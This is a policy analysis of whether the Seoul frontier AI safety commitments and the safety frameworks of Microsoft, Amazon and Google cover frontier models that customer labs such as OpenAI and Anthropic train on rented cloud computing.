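# Do cloud companies' frontier AI safety commitments cover their customers' training?

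## How AI labs train models on rented computers

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model about as capable as the most advanced ones, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Training one takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, often many more, working together for weeks or months. Few AI developers own that many, so most rent them. The best-known providers are Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which are "hyperscalers", companies that run very large data centers and sell computing to others. All three also develop their own frontier models.

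In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the three companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises about severe risks from frontier models, and each has published a framework to carry them out. The commitments cover the signatories' own models, not models that other companies train in their data centers, and none of the three frameworks sets out a review of customers' training runs. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest customers, also signed at Seoul. Their promises apply to the customer lab, meaning the developer that trains its model on another company's computers, and give no stated role to the host, the company that runs the data centers.

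A safety framework is a company's published procedure for testing its frontier models for severe risks and deciding what to do about them. It usually sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, such as giving a novice real help toward a biological weapon, at which the company must add safeguards or stop. Running the tests requires a working copy of the model. When a model is trained on rented computers, the customer lab has that copy rather than the cloud company.

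Training compute is the usual measure of a training run's size. It is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that the chips perform to produce the model. Laws often use a threshold such as 10^26 FLOP to identify frontier models. If each chip performed 10^15 useful operations a second, 100,000 chips would take about twelve days to reach that threshold. Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, because better methods produce more capable models with the same number of operations.

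### From reserved chips to finished weights

The customer lab starts by reserving capacity, sometimes years ahead. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic has already agreed, according to its share prospectus, to buy computing on Google's TPU chips for delivery between 2028 and 2031. The host finds the site and the power, buys or makes the chips, and wires them into a cluster. Once both sides have signed, the host knows who the customer is, how many chips it wants and for how long, but it doesn't need to know what the customer plans to train.

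When the cluster is ready, the host gives the lab access to the machines. From then on, the host handles the electricity, cooling, network and broken parts. The lab installs its own training software and copies in its data.

Then pretraining begins. The lab's program feeds the model text in batches, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusts its weights so that it does slightly better. Weights are the numbers a model learns, and a large model can have hundreds of billions of them. The loop repeats until the lab has used the amount of compute it planned. With thousands of chips running, some are always failing, so the lab periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and restarts from the latest one after a fault. The host's technicians replace the failed parts. They can tell that the chips are busy and drawing power, but only the lab sees how the model does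 on its tests.

A pretrained model is not yet very useful as a product, so the lab trains it further, first on examples of good answers and then with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program rewards successful attempts. These stages are part of the training run, but they need not happen in the same place as the pretraining. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic has built software that decides which workloads run on which chips across its cloud suppliers. This suggests that Anthropic could fairly easily move a single model's training from one host to another, though it doesn't show that Anthropic does so. After such a move, a host that looked only at its own machines would see only part of the run.

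At the end of training, the lab has a set of files containing the model's weights. Anyone who holds those files can run the model. The lab tests the model, and may already have tested some checkpoints during training. It then decides whether to deploy the model, which means making it available for use inside or outside the company. The files may still be on the host's disks at this point.

Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview*, a guide for its cloud customers, sets out a similar division of duties. Customers who rent infrastructure "own the design and implementation of AI models and applications", while Microsoft is responsible for the security of the underlying infrastructure. The guide is less consistent about managed platforms, where Microsoft also runs the training environment. One passage says Microsoft shares responsibility for the model's design and tuning, while another assigns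 both to the customer. A frontier lab that brings its own training software is probably renting infrastructure, so the rule for rented infrastructure would apply to it.

### Renting, reselling and building

A hyperscaler can have three relationships to a frontier model. It can rent computers to a lab that trains its own model. It can sell access to another developer's finished model through a catalogue such as Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Foundry. Or it can train a model itself, which makes the model first-party. A model that someone else developed is third-party, even if its developer trained it on the hyperscaler's computers.

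All three appear in Amazon's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the company's account of its safety practices for that year's summit. Amazon offered infrastructure for training, ran Bedrock with models from Anthropic, Meta, Cohere and others, and built a family of its own called Titan. Its precautions varied accordingly:

- For Titan, Amazon described threat modeling and red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weak points. It wanted to know whether the model added to the harm a malicious person could already do with internet access.
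- For Bedrock, Amazon described filters on what users type and what models produce, automated detection of abuse, and a right to suspend customers who kept breaking the rules.
- For rented machines, Amazon mentioned a channel through which people could report suspicious activity.

The document is older than the Seoul commitments, so it is evidence of how Amazon divided the work in 2023, not of its present policy. The division still makes sense, because a cloud company can test a finished model before listing it in a catalogue, but when it signs a contract to rent out a cluster, the model does not exist yet. A review at the catalogue stage comes too late to affect training, and it misses any model that the lab keeps for internal use or sells only through its own service.

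The same two companies often have more than one of these relationships at once. Anthropic trains on Amazon's chips and sells Claude through Bedrock. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in about 44% of its revenue through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft between January and September 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Reviewing Claude for Bedrock would not mean that Amazon had reviewed the training run that produced it.

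Some arrangements are harder to classify. Amazon and OpenAI have agreed to develop customized models for Amazon's own customer-facing applications. Microsoft has a license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, though an amendment in April 2026 made it non-exclusive (Microsoft, 2026). In both cases the host can put another developer's model into its own products. The scope of the host's safety framework determines whether it treats that model as the host's own.

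### Who trains on whose computers in 2026

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 and had to disclose its main contracts. OpenAI has made no such filing, so its figures come from suppliers' filings and company announcements, which AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) adds up. Press reports cover the hosts' stakes in OpenAI. Neowin's *OpenAI goes multi-cloud as Microsoft agreement shifts to non-exclusive* reports Microsoft's stake, and 张's *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic* relays the Financial Times on Amazon's. ServerNews' *Anthropic арендовала у Microsoft ИИ-мощности ещё на $4,3 млрд* (2026), relaying The Information, reports a late addition to Anthropic's deal with Microsoft.

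| Customer lab | Host | Size of contract | Host's stake in the lab | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Oracle | About $300 billion | – | AIStockWire |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | $250 billion, agreed October 2025 | 27% in October 2025, before Amazon invested | Neowin |
| OpenAI | Amazon | $38 billion, since expanded by $100 billion over eight years | About 5% in August 2026 | Amazon; 张 |
| Anthropic | Google | At least $121.3 billion, to July 2033 | 13.4%, non-voting | Lichtenberg |
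| Anthropic | Amazon | At least $110 billion, to April 2036 | 14.6%, non-voting | Lichtenberg |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, to May 2033, with $4.3 billion added by November 2026 | Holds shares | Zinner; ServerNews |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | – | Forlini |

Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft the minimum amounts in their contracts whether or not it uses the computers, and it can leave a contract only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. The SpaceX figure is a maximum. Zinner explains that either side can cancel the SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice once their initial periods end in early 2027.

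None of the figures measures training alone, since labs also rent computers to run finished models for their users. Webull, an investing site, says Anthropic uses more than a million of Amazon's Trainium chips both to train and to run models. The evidence that OpenAI trains on Amazon's chips is weaker. Amazon links the roughly two gigawatts of Trainium capacity that OpenAI is taking mainly to products that run existing models, along with "other advanced workloads". OpenAI may well train frontier models there, but the announcement does not establish it.

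The largest contract in the table is with a company outside the three hyperscalers. In November 2026, after raising $20 billion, Oracle said its OpenAI contract was fully funded (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). Even if Microsoft, Amazon and Google extended their commitments to every customer, those commitments would not cover training runs on Oracle's or SpaceX's machines.

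Newer labs rent as well. Google Cloud announced in April 2025 that Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, would use Google's TPU chips for its research. But OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 89% of the $1.57 trillion in signed contracts that AIStockWire counts. A cloud company that wanted to review frontier training would therefore have only a few very large customers to start with. It is less clear how many smaller customers it would need to review, because the tally covers only disclosed deals.

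Amazon and Google, which host Anthropic's training, own shares in the company, but these give them very little say over how it trains its models. Both hold only Class N shares, which carry no vote except where the law requires one, so neither can use its shares to vote for a safety review. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of that class as "primarily strategic business partners". A trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company has the power to elect most of the board.

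Hosts' financial interests probably discourage them from interfering with customers' training. At the offering price, Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter to September 30, 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. A host that halted a run by one of these customers would risk its income from that customer, and perhaps the value of its investment.

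Customers have their own reasons to limit their hosts' involvement. Anthropic warns investors that its cloud suppliers, which are also its competitors, may put their own computing needs first and may "gain insight" into its business that helps them compete. A safety review by the host could reveal much more than the host learns now. Anthropic has begun leasing data centers for its own use, partly to depend less on these rivals. Forlini estimates the rent at about $125 billion over five years, though outside partners will still manage the buildings.

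## What the Seoul commitments require, and of whom

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on May 21, 2024, the first day of a summit that Britain and South Korea held in Seoul. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The text is about a thousand words long, with an opening pledge, eight numbered commitments and a few definitions. The companies pledge to "develop and deploy their frontier AI models and systems responsibly" and to show how they have done so by publishing a safety framework before the next summit, which France held in February 2025.

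### From assessing a risk to stopping

Under commitment I, companies assess the risks of their frontier models "across the AI lifecycle". They must do this before deploying a model, but before and during training only "as appropriate", which each company judges for itself. Before training there is no model to test, so an assessment has to be a forecast, perhaps based on the planned compute and the capabilities of earlier models. During training, the developer can test checkpoints. Assessments should consider the model's capabilities, the setting in which people develop and use it, and how well the safeguards work. Where appropriate, they should also consider outside evaluations, for example by independent testers or the company's home government.

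Under Commitment II, each company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, then checks whether a model has crossed one or is getting close. The signatories did not agree on a common threshold. A company can define its own in terms of capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards or the deployment setting, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has crossed it. The company should also explain its choice, give specific examples and take advice from trusted actors such as its home government. Two signatories could therefore test the same model in good faith and reach different verdicts. This would matter if a host reviewed a customer's model, since Microsoft's threshold for help with cyberattacks, for example, need not match OpenAI's.

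Under commitment III, companies explain how they will keep risks within the thresholds, for instance by changing the model's behavior or securing unreleased weights. Commitment IV applies if a model reaches a threshold anyway. The company may continue developing or deploying the model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguards would achieve that, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

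Suppose a lab tests a checkpoint halfway through a training run and finds that the model gives novices real help toward a biological weapon. Its framework treats that ability as intolerable without safeguards. The lab would have to decide whether tightening security and training the model to refuse such requests would reduce the risk enough. If it concluded that nothing would, it would have to abandon the model. The lab makes each of these judgments itself. Not every framework includes the last step. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found conditions for halting development in eight of twelve published frameworks, including Google's and Microsoft's but not Amazon's.

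The remaining commitments cover how companies carry out the first four. Companies promise to keep improving their methods (V), assign people and resources to the work (VI), be open with the public about it (VII), and explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" (VIII). They may withhold information from the public if releasing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society, but they should still share the details with trusted actors, such as their home governments, as appropriate.

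### Whose models?

How much the commitments require of a cloud company depends on which models they cover. The text defines frontier AI in much the usual way, but it doesn't define "develop", "deploy" or "their". The commitments could therefore be read as covering only the models a signatory develops, or as also covering the models in its catalogue or those that customers train on its machines.

The narrow reading rests mostly on the word "their", which appears in the opening undertaking, in commitments I, IV and VIII, and in the headings above the first two groups of commitments. The governments seem to have understood the pledge in the same way. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, says companies would publish how they would measure the risks of "their frontier AI models". In it, Google DeepMind's general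 counsel, Tom Lue, referred to best practices "among leading developers", and neither he nor the Amazon and Microsoft executives who also gave statements mentioned models that customers train. The world leaders' declaration, reproduced in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), recognizes a particular responsibility of organizations "developing and deploying frontier AI" and notes the commitments in that connection.

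The narrow reading is less convincing for models that two companies work on. A possessive doesn't have to mean authorship, since other companies make most of a pharmacy's medicines. OpenAI and Amazon are to develop customized models for Amazon's applications. It would be strange if Amazon could offer one of these models to its customers and have no obligations under the pledge because OpenAI had trained the original.

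The Seoul commitments give some support to including catalogue models. When Amazon offers Claude through Bedrock, it deploys the model in the ordinary sense of the word. Commitment I calls for an assessment before deployment, and a host can assess a finished model. Commitment IV uses the phrase "develop or deploy", so deploying a model might be enough to bring it within the promise. But the opening undertaking is to develop and deploy "their" models, and Claude is still Anthropic's model when Amazon lists it. Several other duties also fit a reseller badly. For example, a reseller can't assess a model before training, when it may not yet have an agreement to list it.

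A host would be responsible for its customers' training only under a broader reading of the text. The best evidence for this reading is at the end of commitment IV, where companies promise not to develop or deploy "a model or system", without the word "their". Companies also agree in commitment I to consider "the context in which they are developed and deployed", and a rented data center is surely part of that context. A list of good practices near the start of the text includes protecting "proprietary and unreleased model weights", again without "their", and a customer's unreleased weights may well be on the host's disks.

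These phrases give little support for the view that the commitments cover customers' models. Commitment IV begins with what companies will do if "their model or system" reaches a threshold, so "a model or system" two sentences later most naturally refers to the same model. The phrase about context is about what a company should consider when it assesses its own model. If anything, it adds to the customer's duties, because Anthropic should consider how secure Amazon's and Google's data centers are when it assesses Claude. The line about weights gives the most support, because a host does help protect what its customers store. But the host could keep those weights safe without asking what the model can do.

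The verbs are a bigger obstacle. A landlord who rents a laboratory to a drug company contributes to the company's drugs, but people don't normally say that the landlord develops them. The drafters could have added "host" or "supply computing for" but didn't, and the text never mentions computing providers. Commitment I gives independent evaluators and governments as examples of outsiders whose evaluations might count, and commitment VIII lists governments, civil society, academics and the public. These are only examples, so the absence of cloud companies is weak evidence by itself, but it is stronger because three of the largest cloud companies were signing.

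In the White House's earlier *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), companies recognized that "different AI actors have different responsibilities depending on their roles". The Seoul text has no equivalent sentence, which would have been an obvious place to add duties specific to hosts.

The narrow reading is therefore the most natural, though it may extend to another developer's model that a signatory builds into its own products. Signatories stated that their approaches "may evolve", and promised to announce changes publicly and give reasons. Microsoft, Amazon or Google could extend its framework to customers' training in this way without the other signatories' agreement.

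### Which customers have signed

Nine of the sixteen original signatories are American: the three cloud companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, Zhipu.ai from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Four more joined on February 7, 2025, and MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI. The UK government's official page for the pledge, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists no later change. METR also counted 20 signatories in December 2025.

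OpenAI and Anthropic are both on the list, so the commitments apply directly to any frontier model either company trains, whoever owns the computers. This means they already cover the developers behind most of the disclosed spending on rented computing. A host's review of their training would partly repeat work these developers have promised to do. It might still be useful as a second opinion, because a lab that decides whether its own model has crossed its own threshold has an interest in the answer. An independent evaluator could also provide one, probably with a smaller conflict of interest than a host that earns billions from the lab.

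A review would add most where the customer has not signed. Safe Superintelligence, which uses Google's chips for its research, is one such customer. If it trained a frontier model on those chips, then on the narrow reading neither company would have promised at Seoul to assess the model, since Safe Superintelligence didn't sign and Google's promise would cover only Google's own models. Such labs may be a small part of the market today, but a host can't assume that the next dangerous model will come from one of its two largest customers.

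When METR compiled *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, its list of published frameworks, it found that six signatories had not yet published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. These labs have promised to set thresholds, but outsiders can't check what they are. Asking to see a lab's framework before signing a large contract would be useful and take a host little effort.

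Labs outside the Seoul list may have made similar promises elsewhere. DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese firms signed a domestic pledge that the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, found strongly similar to the Seoul one. In November 2026, ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, including five that are not Seoul signatories: Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but agreed on no shared limits for risk.

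Governments and others have recently collected several pledges, including the Paris Call, while the Seoul list has stayed the same. In September 2026, the heads of AI companies agreed a one-page accord over lunch at the White House (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder were there, but neither company signed. The six signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In December came the Dumfries House Principles, ten broad statements on responsible development that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. Google and Microsoft were among the signatories (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

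| Pledge | Microsoft | Amazon | Google | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Signed | Signed | Signed | AGORA |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Signed | Stan; Duball |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Signed | Did not sign | Did not sign | Stanciuc |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Signed | Not among the companies named | Signed | LaCasse |

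The Seoul commitments are the only ones of these four that all three cloud companies are known to have signed. This makes them the natural starting point for a shared policy on customers' training, even though they are the oldest.

### What happens when a company breaks a voluntary promise

The Seoul text describes the commitments as "voluntary". It contains no penalties or complaints procedure, and it appoints no one to decide whether a company has met its commitments. Anyone can accuse a signatory of a breach, but the signatory does not have to respond.

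Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025 without a report on its safety tests. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) describes an open letter in which 60 British lawmakers accused the company of violating the Seoul commitments. TIME reports that Google published a first document 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety, and added details of specific evaluations on April 28. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments.

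It is hard to say who was right, because the signatories had promised to report their models' capabilities and limitations publicly without setting a deadline, and they had not defined "deploy". Google called the release "experimental", although within days it had offered the model to all its free users. The lawmakers asked Google to accept that a model is deployed once the public can use it. Under the pledge, no regulator or court had the task of settling the matter. The publicity did lead Google to tell TIME that it had given the model to the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, only after the release, and to name three other outside testers.

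Complaints about missing frameworks have had no more formal effect. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found in February 2025 that most of the original sixteen companies had not met every part of the commitments. The British government showed little interest in making the commitments compulsory when it announced them. Its technology department, asked about this for Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, said the agreements "speak for themselves". The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments in the government's press release, but added that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

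The White House accord is a little firmer on paper. Trump called it "morally binding", and LaCasse reports that a government task force and the developers have since agreed on deadlines. Companies should have internal safety teams and outside evaluators by December 31, 2026, and internal controls and independent review committees a month later. It is unclear what would happen to a company that missed a deadline.

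A complaint against a host over a customer's training would be harder to bring than the lawmakers' complaint against Google. The lawmakers knew about Gemini because Google had released it, but outsiders would seldom know that a customer had begun a training run. Even if they did know, the host would have broken no promise by ignoring the run under the narrow reading of the commitments.

### The record on an earlier pledge

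The most systematic evidence on how well AI companies keep such promises concerns a different pledge, the voluntary commitments the White House obtained in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored all 16 signatories, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google. It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company tests its models with outside experts or has a program to detect insider threats. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed in about 76% of cases, and the whole team settled the rest.

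The average score was 53.3%, and scores ranged from 13.3% for Apple to 83.3% for OpenAI, which earned 25 of the 30 points. Anthropic scored 80%. The three cloud companies were all well above average, with Google at 76.7%, Microsoft at 73.3% and Amazon at 66.7%.

Companies scored especially badly on protecting model weights, the part of the Seoul text closest to a host's ordinary work. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The difference seems to come from Palantir, a data analysis company, which has zero in the paper's summary and full marks in its detailed table. Either way, most companies scored zero. Microsoft scored 67%, and Amazon and Google scored 33% each. These scores are for the companies' own leading models, and are not evidence of how well they protect customers' weights.

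A low score can also mean that a company did the work but didn't disclose it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a company may have good reasons not to describe its security in public. High scores can mislead too, because several companies earned full marks for labeling AI-generated audio and images although they had no models that produced any. The results are therefore better evidence of what companies disclose than of what they do. They also end before the February 2025 deadline for the Seoul frameworks, so they can't show whether companies have kept that promise. They do suggest that the public often can't tell whether a company has carried out a voluntary pledge it signed.

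Wang and colleagues recommend writing commitments for a specific company or a specific role in the supply chain, such as hosting. The White House had asked essentially the same things of every signatory, and some of the promises made little sense for companies that mostly don't develop models. They point to a 2024 White House pledge on sexual abuse imagery, in which Meta and Microsoft took on different obligations because they run different kinds of platforms. The Seoul commitments could likewise have separated Microsoft's obligations as a model developer from its obligations as a host.

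## Which models the Microsoft, Amazon and Google frameworks cover

The safety frameworks of Microsoft, Amazon and Google don't cover customers' training. Each company wrote its own framework, so it could have included customers' training even though the Seoul commitments probably don't require it. All three companies review models they develop themselves, and Microsoft also reviews another developer's model if Microsoft trains it further on a large enough scale. A customer can therefore train a model of any size on these companies' computers without triggering a review under their frameworks.

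A cloud company that decided to extend its commitments to customers' training would probably start with the tests, thresholds and decision rules in its framework, which it already uses for its own models. Some of these would apply fairly easily to a customer's model, but others work only because the cloud company is also the developer.

### Microsoft's triggers before and after February 2026

Microsoft published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in February 2025 and revised it a year later. Under both versions, Microsoft first screens a model with a "leading indicator assessment". It runs the model on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, for six general abilities, including scientific and mathematical reasoning, advanced software engineering, and planning and using tools without help. These abilities aren't dangerous in themselves, but a model that does unusually well on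 the benchmarks is more likely to have dangerous abilities too. Benchmarks stop being useful for this once models score high on them, so Microsoft picks ones on which the best models typically score below 70%.

Under the 2025 version, Microsoft screened any model that its teams were optimizing for frontier capabilities, or that it otherwise expected might have them. It counted a model as having frontier capabilities if it went well beyond the existing frontier in one of the six abilities, or beat it in most of them. Microsoft also screened "any model pre-trained using more than 10^26 FLOPs".

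The February 2026 version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* has neither trigger. Microsoft now screens "any model that is in scope for frontier model requirements under applicable laws", and gives the EU's AI Act and laws in California and New York as examples. It also screens existing models that it has heavily fine-tuned, or trained further, under a rule explained below.

The change ties the framework's scope to how legislators and regulators define a frontier model, so Microsoft's screening broadens or narrows when a legal definition does, even if the framework isn't revised. Microsoft also has less discretion, because its own expectations about a model no longer matter. This could help or hurt safety. A small but unusually capable model would have qualified in 2025 because its team was aiming for the frontier, but under the new wording it might qualify only if a law covers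 it.

### Does "any model" include a customer's?

Read literally, "any model" pretrained above 10^26 FLOP includes one that OpenAI pretrains in a Microsoft data center. The 2026 wording also covers OpenAI's largest models, since they fall under frontier AI laws. On this broad reading, Microsoft has already promised to screen its biggest customers' models.

The literal reading can't be quite right, though, because it would include Gemini models that Google trains in its own data centers, and Microsoft can't test those during pretraining. "Any model" plausibly means either any model trained on Microsoft's computers or any model that Microsoft develops.

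The rest of the document favors the second. Microsoft introduces the screening as applying to "Microsoft's most advanced models". In the security section, it says it operates the infrastructure on which "its models" will be trained and deployed. Microsoft was clearly thinking about its data centers there and could easily have mentioned the other models trained in them. Both phrases appear in the 2025 version and the current one.

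The most direct evidence is in an appendix to the 2026 version, where Microsoft writes that the framework "governs first party frontier model development at Microsoft". This scope probably applies to every risk, although the sentence appears only in the entries for loss of control and harmful manipulation, two risks that Microsoft added that year. The sentence describes the framework as a whole, and a single screening test determines whether a model is assessed for any of the risks, so it would be odd for the set of models to vary from one risk to another. The sentence is new in 2026, so it isn't direct evidence of what Microsoft meant by "any model" a year earlier.

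The wide reading also has a practical problem. Microsoft runs its screening during pretraining, after pretraining, after the later stages of training, and before deployment. To screen a customer's model this way, it would need a copy of the customer's checkpoints at each stage. The framework has no procedure for requesting them or for handling a customer's refusal. It seems very unlikely that Microsoft meant to take on a duty this large without including a way to carry it out.

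### What happens when a Microsoft model fails the screening

Under Microsoft's framework, a model that shows frontier capabilities gets a deeper assessment for specific dangers. The 2025 version listed three: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; and advanced autonomy, which includes doing AI research without people. The current version adds loss of control and harmful manipulation, but Microsoft is still researching how to test for these two and has set no thresholds for them.

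For the other three, Microsoft scores the model low, medium, high or critical, and defines these levels in words rather than numbers. On weapons, for example, a model scores medium if it gives some help to an expert with a known threat, high if it gives meaningful help to someone with a general science education, and critical if it greatly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person.

Testers have to try to find the most the model can do before they score it. They may fine-tune it on the dangerous task, connect it to tools, or set up several copies to work together, because a determined attacker could do the same. Outside experts sometimes test the model themselves or review Microsoft's tests. Microsoft staff who are independent of the model's development team decide when to involve them.

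A model that scores high or critical needs safeguards that lower its score to medium or low, such as training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring how people use it, or releasing it first to a small group. Microsoft then tests the model again. The executives responsible for Microsoft's AI governance program, or their delegates, receive the results with a recommendation and make the final decision on whether to deploy it. If Microsoft finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce, it promises to "pause development and deployment" until better methods exist.

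The framework specifies who approves a deployment but not who would order a pause in training. This matters little inside one company, where the same executives could presumably do both. A host and a customer lab would need to settle this early when negotiating a contract, because they might disagree about whether the risk was too great.

### The one-third rule for fine-tuning

The 2026 version added a rule for when "Microsoft substantially fine-tunes first- or third-party models". Fine-tuning is substantial when it takes more than a third of the compute used to train the base model. Developers often keep that figure secret, so if Microsoft doesn't know it for a third-party frontier model, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

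Suppose a base model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The threshold would be a third of that, or 10^26 FLOP, so Microsoft could use 5 × 10^25 FLOP to adapt the model without triggering the rule, but not 1.2 × 10^26. If Microsoft didn't know the base model's compute, the lower default threshold would apply. A cluster that took about twelve days to reach 10^26 FLOP would reach the default threshold in under ten hours.

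| Who fine-tunes | Base model's compute | Fine-tuning compute | Threshold | Screening under this rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | No |
| Microsoft | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | Yes |
| Microsoft | Unknown | 5 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | Yes |
| A customer, on Microsoft's chips | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | None | No |

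If Microsoft later learned that the unknown model in the third row had taken 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, the fine-tuning would be only a sixtieth of the original compute, and the rule would no longer apply. The default is therefore cautious for large models. Microsoft also doesn't explain whether several rounds of fine-tuning count together. Two rounds at 30% each would total well over a third, though neither would reach it alone.

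Most fine-tuning uses far less than a third of the original compute, so Microsoft could often adapt an OpenAI model for a product under its license without coming near the threshold. The rule probably matters most if Microsoft builds its own frontier model from another developer's model.

The last row matters most to customers. If a startup downloads an open-weight model, rents a cluster from Microsoft, and fine-tunes the model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, the job would not require screening. The same job would require screening if Microsoft ran it, even though it used the same machines and produced an equally capable model.

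There is a reasonable case for the distinction, because Microsoft is better placed to review a model when it does the training itself. It then holds the new weights, can test them, and decides whether to release them, while in the startup's case all three are up to the startup. But the model would be just as dangerous in the startup's hands, and the startup may have no safety framework. By including third-party models, Microsoft has also accepted that somebody else's model can need a fresh review after heavy fine-tuning.

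Customers' fine-tuning comes up in one other place in the framework. After deploying one of its own models, Microsoft repeats the deeper assessment if the model's risk profile changes materially, and it gives "the ability to fine-tune the model" as an example of such a change. So before Microsoft lets customers train its model further, it may have to consider what they could turn it into. This review covers Microsoft's model and doesn't extend to what any particular customer makes.

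### Amazon's own frontier models

Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework for the Paris summit in February 2025 and promised to revisit it at least once a year. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), who work on responsible AI at Amazon, were still applying the Paris version in January 2026, when they reported on the model Nova 2.0 Lite.

Amazon's framework has the simplest scope of the three. Amazon commits not to deploy "frontier AI models developed by Amazon" that exceed its thresholds without appropriate safeguards. The framework uses similar phrases throughout, such as "an Amazon frontier model" and "our models", and almost nothing in it suggests that it covers models developed by others. It doesn't define "frontier" and has no compute threshold, which leaves Amazon to decide which of its own models qualify.

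This wording is harder to apply to the customized models that OpenAI and Amazon have agreed to develop together. Unlike Microsoft, Amazon has no rule about how much further training makes a model its own. If OpenAI does most of the development, Amazon could argue that it hasn't "developed" the model and that its framework doesn't apply, even though Amazon releases it to the public.

Amazon tests its frontier models during training and before deployment, and again before any major update that could make a deployed model more capable. It looks for three abilities:

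- The model could give a non-expert enough expert-level instruction to reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It could enable a moderately skilled person to discover valuable new software vulnerabilities and automate attacks that use them.
- It could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks.

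The first two count only if the model adds materially to what people can already do with other publicly available tools or research.

Amazon first measures the most the model can do, which it calls a maximal capability evaluation, and then tests whether its safeguards are adequate. If the model crosses a threshold, the testing team reports this to the chief security officer, legal counsel and the senior vice president in charge of the model's development, who probably wants to see it launched. Amazon's senior leadership approves the safeguards and makes the final "go/no-go decision".

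Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) published the first full evaluation under the framework, *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*. Nova Premier was Amazon's most capable model at the time. It could take in text, images and video, and its outputs could be used to train smaller models. The team tested it in all three areas with automated benchmarks, expert red teaming and uplift studies. An uplift study estimates how much a model helps with a task by comparing a group of people who use it with a group who have only existing tools, such as internet search. The team concluded that Nova Premier was safe for public release.

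The company that built the model also evaluated it, so the verdict isn't independent, but the evaluation is still a useful example of what a review requires. Benchmarks need only access to the model and some computing time. Red teaming and uplift studies also need people, including specialists in biology and security, and the volunteers need a model they can use. A host could run benchmarks on a customer's checkpoint in the middle of training if the customer gave it access, but it could hardly run an uplift study on every checkpoint without delaying the project.

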